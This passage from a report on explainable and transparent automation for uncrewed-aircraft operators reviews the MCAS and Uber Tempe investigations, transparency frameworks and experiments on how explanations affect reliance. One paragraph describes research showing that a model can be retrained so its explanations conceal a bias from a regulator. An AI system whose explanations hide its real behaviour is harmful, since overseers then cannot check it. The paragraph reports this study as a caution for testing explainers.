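The redesigned display moves most of the paragraph onto the map. It shows the present route as a dashed line and the proposed one as a solid line. A widening cone shows where the contact may go, given its uncertain heading, and a tag on the storm reads "6 min old". The remaining text is "Contact crosses route in 90 seconds. Storm north." Those eight words take 2 seconds to read, and the operator has 5 seconds available. The full paragraph is available on request and is recorded for the debriefing.

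The original paragraph would still be too long if spoken. At an assumed 150 words a minute, it would take 16 seconds. The eight-word version would take about 3 seconds, and the operator could check the map while listening.

The paragraph stated the cause, but the picture only shows a contact crossing a route, so the operator has to infer that the planner reacted to it. If the real cause was a faulty fuel reading, the highlighted contact is as misleading as a false sentence. Software should therefore highlight only the hazards that the explainer has identified as causes, and the supplier should test the highlights for faithfulness as it would test text.

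Even the shorter version fails if the operator spends the first 6 seconds on another aircraft, because only 9 remain and the steps take 10. The display also has to show what will happen if nobody responds. In what Kong and colleagues call soft protection, the machine warns and explains but leaves the action to the person, who may override it wrongly. In hard protection, the machine acts by itself, which can provoke unexpected responses from an operator who doesn't know the system well. A countdown labelled "Turns south in 9 s unless rejected" would at least make hard protection predictable.

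### MCAS, a simple rule missing from the manuals

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, describes a system that nobody had explained to the pilots, although it was easy to explain.

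The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that the new aircraft would handle like earlier 737s and pilots would not need simulator training for it. When the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switch, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later.

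MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the other, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The stabiliser could travel no more than 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit.

The MCAS model was explainable by any of Lipton's standards. Its rule was short enough to fit on a card, and a pilot could have used it to predict what the software would do next. But pilots were not given the rule. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and out of the training on differences from the earlier 737, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would deal with a fault.

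The crew did not get the explanation from the cockpit either. They had a continuous stall warning that shook the control column, messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a growing force on the controls, but none of these identified MCAS. The turning trim wheel showed that the stabiliser was moving but not why, and KNKT thinks the noise of the stall warning may have masked the wheel's sound. The certified design included a message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

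Model explainability was present, but the explanation was missing. The cockpit's functional interface worked in the sense that the switches to cut off the electric trim were within reach, but nothing in the cockpit identified the cause of the nose-down movements.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault with the same gaps in their manuals. It took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to cut off the electric trim, and they then flew on to Jakarta. So a crew could save the aircraft without knowing that MCAS existed. But they had help from an engineer, who had briefed the captain about the replaced sensor, and from a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned that the aircraft was diving. KNKT concludes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the accident crew's chances, though two flights can't show by how much.

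A new message might not have solved the problem. KNKT also found that the number of alerts hid the real problem, and another message could have made this worse. The better design would have identified the single sensor disagreement that caused most of the alerts and displayed it first, for example as "Angle-of-attack sensors disagree. MCAS trimming nose down." The pilots would still have needed to have practised what to do next.

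KNKT found many other failures:

- Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, a category that did not call for a detailed failure analysis, and never simulated one at the full 2.5 degrees.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly within about three seconds.
- The FAA did not oversee the changes to MCAS closely enough.
- A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement sensor.
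- The previous crew's written report left out the stall warning and the use of the cut-off switches.
- The accident crew coordinated poorly. The captain had been countering MCAS with the trim switch but did not mention this when he handed over control.

In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) summarises the report as identifying Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required other factors. An explanation would have addressed only some of those factors. If the automation had compared both sensors before acting, an explanation might have been unnecessary on this flight.

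### Tempe, a detailed record and a late alarm

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lets readers compare what the software recorded with the alerts that reached the operator.

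| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and labels it a vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "other" and "vehicle" several times | None |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle", with a stationary predicted path | None |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other"; the object is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around it | None |
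| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the software holds back braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | The software begins a gradual slowdown | A sound |

Two written rules in the software caused these changing labels to lead to a collision. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. When it detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay to prevent needless violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

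The model was partly explainable. Investigators could state both rules exactly and follow their effects from one tenth of a second to the next. The labels are harder to explain, because a log of labels records the classifier's outputs but not what in the sensor data led to them. The NTSB does identify one gap in the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The operator got no explanation at the time. A tablet on the centre console displayed the route and the vehicle's movement, and had buttons for marking unusual events so that the operator could report odd behaviour to the company. For the last 19 minutes of the trip, the tablet presented nothing that needed a response. The only hazard alert was the sound 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

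A better explanation on that tablet would probably not have saved Herzberg. The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet, from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so an attentive operator reading four words a second could have taken in about five words. A loud, early alarm would have been more useful. The Volvo's collision warning could have given one, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two might have interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car's automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

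The NTSB also ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor, in contrast with the Lion Air crash. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

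The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the operator. The company had assessed risks poorly, had supervised its operators ineffectively although it had the tools, and had no adequate measures against the complacency that comes with watching a reliable machine. The NTSB also cited weak state oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A second person in the car might have been watching the road, but Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test vehicle to one. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise affiliate, used two.

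## Transparency, and how it differs from explanation

The tablet in Uber's test vehicle did not show that the software kept relabelling the person crossing the road. A display of the changing labels would have let an attentive operator see that the software had not settled on what it was detecting, but it would not have explained why. Many researchers use "transparency" for this kind of live view. They disagree about where transparency ends and explanation begins, and Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that people often use the two words interchangeably. The National Academies also list organisational, data and algorithmic transparency, and regulators use the word in their own ways. For someone supervising aircraft, the relevant sense is narrower and covers what they can find out about the machine in order to work with it.

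### Three levels on one display

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, treat transparency as a quality of the interface. It is how well the interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, borrows its three levels from Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

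- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers projections: the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty attached to both.

In Endsley's model, awareness accumulates from one level to the next. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate aspects, so a display can leave one out. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

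A planner for mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles can illustrate the levels of transparency. At Level 1, a map can show a possible route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. At Level 2, a vehicle's icon can be larger the sooner the vehicle would arrive, and the icon's opacity can show how well the vehicle's equipment suits the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the planner did not choose the closest vehicle. At Level 3, wide margins around a projected path can show that the vehicle may not follow it exactly.

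The Level 2 icons show facts about the vehicles, and the operator has to infer the planner's reason from them, so the icons need the same faithfulness test as the highlighted hazards on the redesigned display.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the model so that information flows both ways. In one of its projects, a robot carrying supplies for an infantry squad displayed its interpretation of what the soldiers around it were doing, which would let them notice if it was wrong. A route planner could show that it is treating a contact as unidentified because the operator has not yet labelled it.

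### Live views and looking back

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, distinguishes explainability from transparency mainly by time. Explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why the system behaves as it does, and is separate from the system's actions. Transparency is provided in real time through the operator's interface and covers everything the operator needs for situation awareness.

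The National Academies committee draws nearly the same distinction and agrees with Endsley that, in fast-moving operations, explanations mostly improve the operator's mental model for next time. It adds that when operators have time to read and think, both explanations and display transparency can affect the current decision.

Transparency and explanation partly overlap. Endsley's list of what an operator needs to understand includes the reasons and logic behind the system's current actions. The committee also acknowledges that an explanation can arrive with a decision, or before it if the explainer anticipates the question.

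### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, calls an agent transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies what it has disclosed. The thesis builds on a framework he first published in 2021, which relates both ideas to interpretability and understandability. These two terms describe what the person comes to know as a result.

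"80% sure" discloses a number. "80% sure, because the contact's heading is uncertain" also clarifies it. Neither version guarantees that the operator has understood.

### One message under three schemes

Suppose the ground station displays "Diverting south because of a radar contact, 80% sure" while the operator can still reject the diversion.

| Part of the message | Chen and colleagues | Endsley and the National Academies | Verhagen |
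|---|---|---|---|
| "Diverting south" | Transparency, Level 1 | Display transparency | Disclosed |
| "because of a radar contact" | Transparency, Level 2 | Explainability by its content, display transparency by its timing | Clarified |
| "80% sure" | Transparency, Level 3 | Display transparency | Disclosed |
| What the operator now believes | Outside the definition, though the aim of it | Situation awareness and mental model | Interpretability and understandability |

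The schemes disagree most about how to classify the reason. Chen and colleagues treat it as part of transparency, while Verhagen treats it as the part that makes the message an explanation. This matters in a contract because a supplier using Verhagen's terms could fill an order for a "transparent planner" with only the route and the percentage, whereas one using Chen and colleagues' three-level model might feel obliged to add the reason. A buyer can avoid the problem by listing the items the screen must show.

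Whether a reason is labelled transparency or explainability affects the display only if a designer uses the label to decide when to show it. A designer who classes every reason as explainability, and saves explainability for the debriefing, would remove "because of a radar contact" from the live display. An operator who had just heard the contact's pilot identify himself on the radio could not then tell that this news undermines the diversion. The phrase takes little more than a second to read. Its length and its relevance to the decision are better grounds for deciding whether to show it than its category.

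There is a smaller disagreement about where goals belong. Chen and colleagues put them at Level 1. Sanneman and Shah, in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, put them at Level 2 because a goal can explain an action. They also call the information at all three levels explanation. The placement of goals matters only when the display leaves out a level. If it drops Level 2 under time pressure, the goal "keeping clear of the contact" would stay on the screen in Chen and colleagues' scheme but not in Sanneman and Shah's.

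It is clearest to classify content and timing separately. "Diverting south" and "80% sure" are display transparency, while "because of a radar contact" is an explanation, even though the interface delivers it live. Verhagen separates the message from the understanding it produces, which affects testing because inspecting the screen does not show what operators understood.

### Eighty per cent sure of what?

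None of the three schemes specifies what the percentage refers to, and this affects the design more than most of their disagreements do. The National Academies cite a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty enters at four points, so the percentage shown for the diversion could mean four different things.

| Source of uncertainty | What "80% sure" would mean | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
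| Data | The radar return is a real object | Check another sensor |
| Comprehension | The object is an aircraft and not a flock of birds | Look at a camera picture |
| Projection | The contact will cross the planned route | Wait for the next radar sweep, if there is time |
| Decision | The southern route will keep the aircraft clear | Compare another route |

A designer who knows what the number describes can put it next to that item. Uncertainty about the contact's path belongs around the contact on the map, and uncertainty about the southern route belongs on that route.

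A bare probability may be a poor way to show uncertainty. Chen and colleagues reviewed the research on displaying uncertainty and found it "anything but clear", but they suggest using graphics, ranges or confidence limits instead. One reason is that the scale affects how large a change looks. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but as odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), it is a roughly fivefold increase, from 19:1 to 99:1. They also cite an air traffic control experiment by Bass and colleagues, in which marking the uncertainty around speeds and headings with colours and symbols worked better than giving the system's single probability estimate. Adding the projected paths did not significantly increase accuracy.

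### Adding one level at a time

Mercado and colleagues ran the best-known test of the three levels, which *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes. Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a main plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The National Academies quote the gains:

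| Added to the display | Correct use of the agent | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Level 2) | +11% | +12% |
| Projection with uncertainty (Level 3) | +2% | +14% |

Showing the agent's reasoning improved participants' acceptance of good plans and their rejection of bad ones by about the same amount. Showing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejection, which is the harder part of appropriate reliance. Neither workload nor response time rose. But an agent that is wrong three times in eight keeps people alert to errors, and the experiment does not show whether the same display would help an operator who has seen forty sensible diversions in a row.

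Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other projections. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, performance was again best with everything on the display, and workload did not increase, but this time people responded significantly more slowly as information was added. A few extra seconds would matter little in mission planning, but they would matter a great deal if an aircraft had to turn within fifteen seconds.

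In a third experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the supply-carrying robot. Adding projections to the display helped them understand the robot's reasoning and predict what it would do. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Trust was highest with projections but without uncertainty, though it did not fall significantly when uncertainty was added. Workload did not differ between the displays.

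More detail can also worsen performance. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people guided a convoy through a simulated environment while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation, another also received a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third received the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone reduced complacency and improved their choices without adding to perceived workload. The group that also saw the report's age performed at about the level of the group given no reason.

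The researchers suspect that people found the time ambiguous. A ground station that tags a storm "6 min old" could cause the same confusion, but removing the tag would be a mistake because operators need it to notice a frozen weather feed. They need unambiguous wording and training to judge when the data is too old.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the reasons no longer helped overall. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than the others when the agent gave reasons. Reasons seem to help most when people cannot already see the facts behind them.

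### When a confidence figure makes no difference

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested transparency and confidence separately. In the study, 131 students each completed 200 short missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of a recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the recommender had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had factored in. About half the students also saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 and 60 per cent.

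The fuller display led students to accept more of the good advice, decide faster and report less workload. It did not help them reject bad advice, even though it exposed errors such as an overlooked storm or headwind, whose symbol was missing from the chart. Students also became more inclined to agree with the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This conflicts with Mercado and colleagues' finding that greater transparency helped people reject bad advice. One possible reason is that their agent's mistakes came from missing information about the mission, while the students had to find errors in a calculation.

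Confidence information made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although students did use it. On "somewhat" confident missions they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The labels could not have helped much by themselves. Over 100 missions, half with each label, always accepting the advice gives 45 + 30 = 75 right choices. Advice labelled "somewhat" is still right 60 per cent of the time, so rejecting it lowers the total to 45 + 20 = 65. Confidence information did reduce over-reliance in an earlier study of pilots and icing by McGuirl and Sarter, but that system was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low.

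| Right choices per 100, with equal numbers of each label and two options | 90% and 60% | 89% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 75 | 57 |
| Accept only when confidence is high | 65 | 82 |

A change in a confidence figure affects the best decision only if the figure crosses the threshold at which the operator should act differently. For a diversion, that threshold depends on the penalties for diverting and for a conflict. Suppose a diversion carries a penalty of 3 points for fuel, a conflict carries a penalty of 100 points, and *p* is the probability that the contact will cross the route. The average penalty for staying on course is then 100*p*, so diverting is better whenever *p* is above 3 per cent. The operator should therefore divert at either 80 or 60 per cent, but a change from 5 to 1 per cent would mean the aircraft could stay on course.

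Low confidence might still help by prompting the operator to examine the reasons more closely. A test for that effect did not find it, but the students in the study had only one task. The researchers suggest that confidence may be more useful to someone who has other work and little time to check.

### Reviews and null results

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. The National Academies cite a review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues that found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi (2023) contrasts this approach with two narrative reviews, of 17 and five studies. A meta-analysis estimates how large and consistent the effects are, while narrative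 reviews describe the pattern of results.

Transparency can have real effects even when the average effect is inconclusive, because some displays may help while others hurt. The abstract of her talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, is consistent with this. It reports that different versions of transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, which used a machine-learning system that advises on equipment maintenance, found no evidence that showing a rationale improved reliance or effectiveness. With only 24 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 2024 paper also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, summarises the same work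 as a sign that projections can lead to over-trust in an unreliable agent.

Professionals have done better with transparent displays. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting, but not mental workload.

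Workload rises in some studies. Helldin and colleagues found that showing sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classification of targets, but they took longer and worked harder. Kunze and colleagues found that information about uncertainty improved both trust and people's ability to take over from an automated system, but also increased their workload. In both studies, the added workload came with information about uncertainty, which takes effort to weigh. A supplier therefore cannot cite research on "transparency" as evidence for a particular display, and has to test its own.

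### Depending on the machine

The benefit also depends on how closely the person and the machine work together. Verhagen compared communication styles in simulated teams and varied interdependence, or how much each partner needed the other to complete the task. Interdependence changed how transparency and explanations affected the team. In a related experiment, he found initial evidence that acting jointly with a machine helps people match their trust to its ability.

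For a ground station, this suggests that one display may not suit every division of labour. An operator who approves each route has a stake in every proposal and gets regular feedback on the planner's judgement. An operator who only hears about exceptions has less of both, and may need more information to understand the few proposals that arrive. Verhagen's experiments did not test this case, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to test a display before moving it from one arrangement to the other.

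### Should transparency wait until after the flight?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that long explanations belong outside the busiest moments, but they disagree about whether people should have a live view of what the system is doing. The National Academies summarise an argument by the human factors researcher Christopher Miller (not the Miller who surveyed research on explanation) that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review what an AI system is doing. He therefore argues that designers should provide transparency beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings.

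Each diversion took the operator 10 seconds with the redesigned display and 18 with the full paragraph. If a proposal arrives every 20 seconds, the short display takes up roughly half the operator's time and the paragraph 90 per cent. If one arrives every 15 seconds, the paragraph would need 120 per cent of the operator's time, and even the short display leaves only a third of it for everything else. With enough aircraft, any display would take more time than the operator has.

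The reply, which the committee associates with Endsley and the US Air Force, is that operators need to see what a system is doing because preparation goes out of date when the system keeps learning. Preparation also cannot tell them about events that happen during the flight, such as the weather feed freezing.

The experiments do not settle whether transparency increases workload. Several found no increase, including Selkowitz's, in which participants had a second task. But participants in these studies had far less to handle than an operator with several aircraft and a radio, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that its task lacked the multitasking of real operations. The committee left open the research question of which information to provide in real time, in training or in later review.

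Much of the disagreement disappears if designers sort the information by how quickly it changes.

| Information | When it changes | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The planner does not take fuel into account | With a new software version | Training and update notices |
| On this mission, it will divert for any contact within five kilometres | Between missions | Briefing |
| The contact is closing and the weather data are six minutes old | Within seconds or minutes | Live display |
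| Why the planner preferred south to north | Never, once the diversion has happened | Debriefing, or on request in flight |

Endsley uses the 737 MAX as her example of transparency. Its pilots needed to know both the MCAS rule and that the two sensors disagreed. They could have learned the rule on the ground, because it was the same on every flight, but only the cockpit could have shown them the disagreement during the flight.

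Miller's argument is strongest for the rows about the software version and the mission, and Endsley's is strongest for the row about the contact and the weather. This sorting holds only if the planner does not change during a flight. If it adjusted its behaviour in the air, something the operator learned in training could become false before landing, and the operator would need to see the change on the live display.

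## Does an explainable model make a safer team?

People who build and buy explainable systems often justify the effort by promising safety. Kong and colleagues call explainability central to mutual understanding and trust in safety-critical teams, and they cite Shahin and colleagues for the claim that explainable interfaces reduce accidents. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. An explainable model yields faithful explanations.
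2. People who receive faithful explanations understand the machine.
3. People who understand the machine rely on it appropriately.
4. A team that relies on its machine appropriately is safer.

If a supplier has shown only that its planner is explainable, any conclusion about safety depends on all four steps. Most of the experiments concern the second and third steps, and most participants did online tasks such as judging reviews, flats or used cars. These tasks carried no risk of a crash, so a "safer" team in this research usually means one that is right more often.

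### From the model to a faithful explanation

An explainable model doesn't help a team if nobody explains it to its members. The rule behind MCAS would have fitted on a card, but the pilots never received it.

A post-hoc explainer can also fail because somebody has altered the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) shows that further training designed to change a neural network's explanations can alter what standard methods produce greatly, with little loss of accuracy. The paper describes a hypothetical lazy developer who finds a bias in an income-prediction model and, instead of fixing it, adjusts the model until the explanations no longer reveal it. A regulator who sees only the altered model could not tell. The result also suggests that two planners with nearly equal accuracy can produce very different explanations, so even an honest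 supplier needs to test an explainer again on this year's planner if it worked on last year's.

Experimenters can be sure an explanation is faithful if they choose a model small enough to show in full, because the display is then the explanation. If people still make poor decisions, the cause must lie in a later step.

### From an explanation to understanding

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about a flat by a fixed dollar amount and adds up the results. Some participants had a version that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a version that used eight. Some saw the dollar amounts, while others saw only the prediction.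 The two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every flat, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who saw the two-fact model with its dollar amounts guessed best. Those who saw all eight amounts guessed worse than people who saw none.

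*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested understanding in a setting closer to a team. In the first study, 48 people watched a human player and a software robot work together in the video game Minecraft. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with factual questions to measure their situation awareness. Each participant saw the robot with no explanation, with a short status phrase, and with a display of the small decision trees that controlled it.

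Both explanations helped people understand the robot's decisions, and the trees also helped them predict what it would do. Neither improved their perception of the scene, probably because they could already see both players' screens.

Explanations can therefore help people understand small models. But the robot's trees had only four end points each, and participants in this study watched rather than played. An operator who has to understand a fifty-rule planner while managing several aircraft has a harder job.

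### From understanding to appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance strictly, as being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate machine will score well but does not meet this definition, because they are only complying.

By this standard, the readable model of flat prices did not help. On ordinary flats, people who could see the two-fact model's workings followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-fact version, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than people who could not.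 A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, showed the same pattern.

The researchers suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In their fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of the readable model essentially disappeared for them.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in earlier studies that had concluded that explanations improve people's decisions. In one, people spotted deceptive hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone managed 87 per cent. When the AI is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their score.

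Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

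On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, better than either alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence on any of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

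Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, found a similar pattern in a setting closer to the ground station. Their 57 participants, all with some experience with AI, checked 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14. Participants recorded a first judgement and could change it after using their group's interface. One group saw only the software's verdict, another had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chat assistant about the same explanations.

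| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but people who had them did little better than the 70 per cent they would have scored by accepting the software's verdict on every alert. The researchers had deliberately made the software's stated confidence a poor guide to its correctness. This made the test harsh but realistic, since learned models can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

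### Better answers and more accepted errors

A team can become more accurate and still miss more of the machine's mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner advises whether an aircraft needs to divert and is right 85 per cent of the time. The answer is either yes or no, so overriding a wrong answer produces the right one. Without explanations, the operator accepts 90 per cent of right advice and overrides 50 per cent of wrong advice. With explanations, the rates are 96 and 30 per cent.

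| Per 100 proposals | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85 × 0.90 = 76.5 | 85 × 0.96 = 81.6 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 15 × 0.50 = 7.5 | 15 × 0.30 = 4.5 |
| **Team right** | **84.0** | **86.1** |
| Right advice overridden | 85 × 0.10 = 8.5 | 85 × 0.04 = 3.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 × 0.50 = 7.5 | 15 × 0.70 = 10.5 |

The team used to do slightly worse than the planner alone and now does slightly better. But the team accepts planner errors in 10.5 per cent of cases, up from 7.5 per cent.

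Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its measure, *d*′, converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve, *z*, and subtracts one from the other:

- Without explanations: *d*′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.50) = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28
- With explanations: *d*′ = *z*(0.96) − *z*(0.70) = 1.75 − 0.52 = 1.23

The operator tells right advice from wrong about as well as before and simply says yes more often.

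For every 100 proposals, explanations add 3 accepted errors and remove 5.1 mistaken overrides. They do more harm than good if an accepted error is more than 1.7 times (5.1 ÷ 3) as harmful as a mistaken override.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error can differ greatly in the harm they do. A pilot who ignores a valid jamming alert may lose the aircraft, while one who believes a false alert aborts a mission needlessly. At the ground station, the ratio of the two harms depends on which mistakes the planner tends to make. Suppose again that the penalty is 100 points for a conflict and 3 points for a needless diversion.

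| Penalty per 100 proposals | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's errors are all missed conflicts, and the mistaken overrides are all needless diversions | 775.5 | 1,060.2 |
| The planner's errors are all needless diversions, and the mistaken overrides all cancel necessary ones | 872.5 | 371.5 |

The two rows are extremes, and a real planner would make both kinds of mistake. But acceptance rates are the same in both rows, while the explanations make the team much worse in one and much better in the other. A buyer who knows only that accuracy rose by 2.1 points cannot tell which row is closer to the truth.

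Explanations could also hurt the team if the planner became less accurate, for example in weather its training did not cover. Explanations add correct team decisions in 6 per cent of the cases where the planner is right and remove them in 20 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. If the operator's habits stay the same, these effects cancel out when the planner is right 77 per cent of the time. If the planner were right 70 per cent of the time, explanations would lower the team's accuracy from 78 to 76.2 per cent.

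Accepted errors are also more worrying because neither the planner nor the operator has caught them, whereas the planner can still warn an operator who wrongly overrides it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied a case very like this example. Each of their 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model had assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together, and the researchers chose the cars so that its overall verdict was right 75 per cent of the time. The groups ranged from one that saw only the overall verdict to one that saw all three verdicts, each with its reasons.

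| | Overall verdict only | Three verdicts with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Final decisions that were right | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice overridden, share of all cases | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted, share of all cases | 14.1% | 16.1% |

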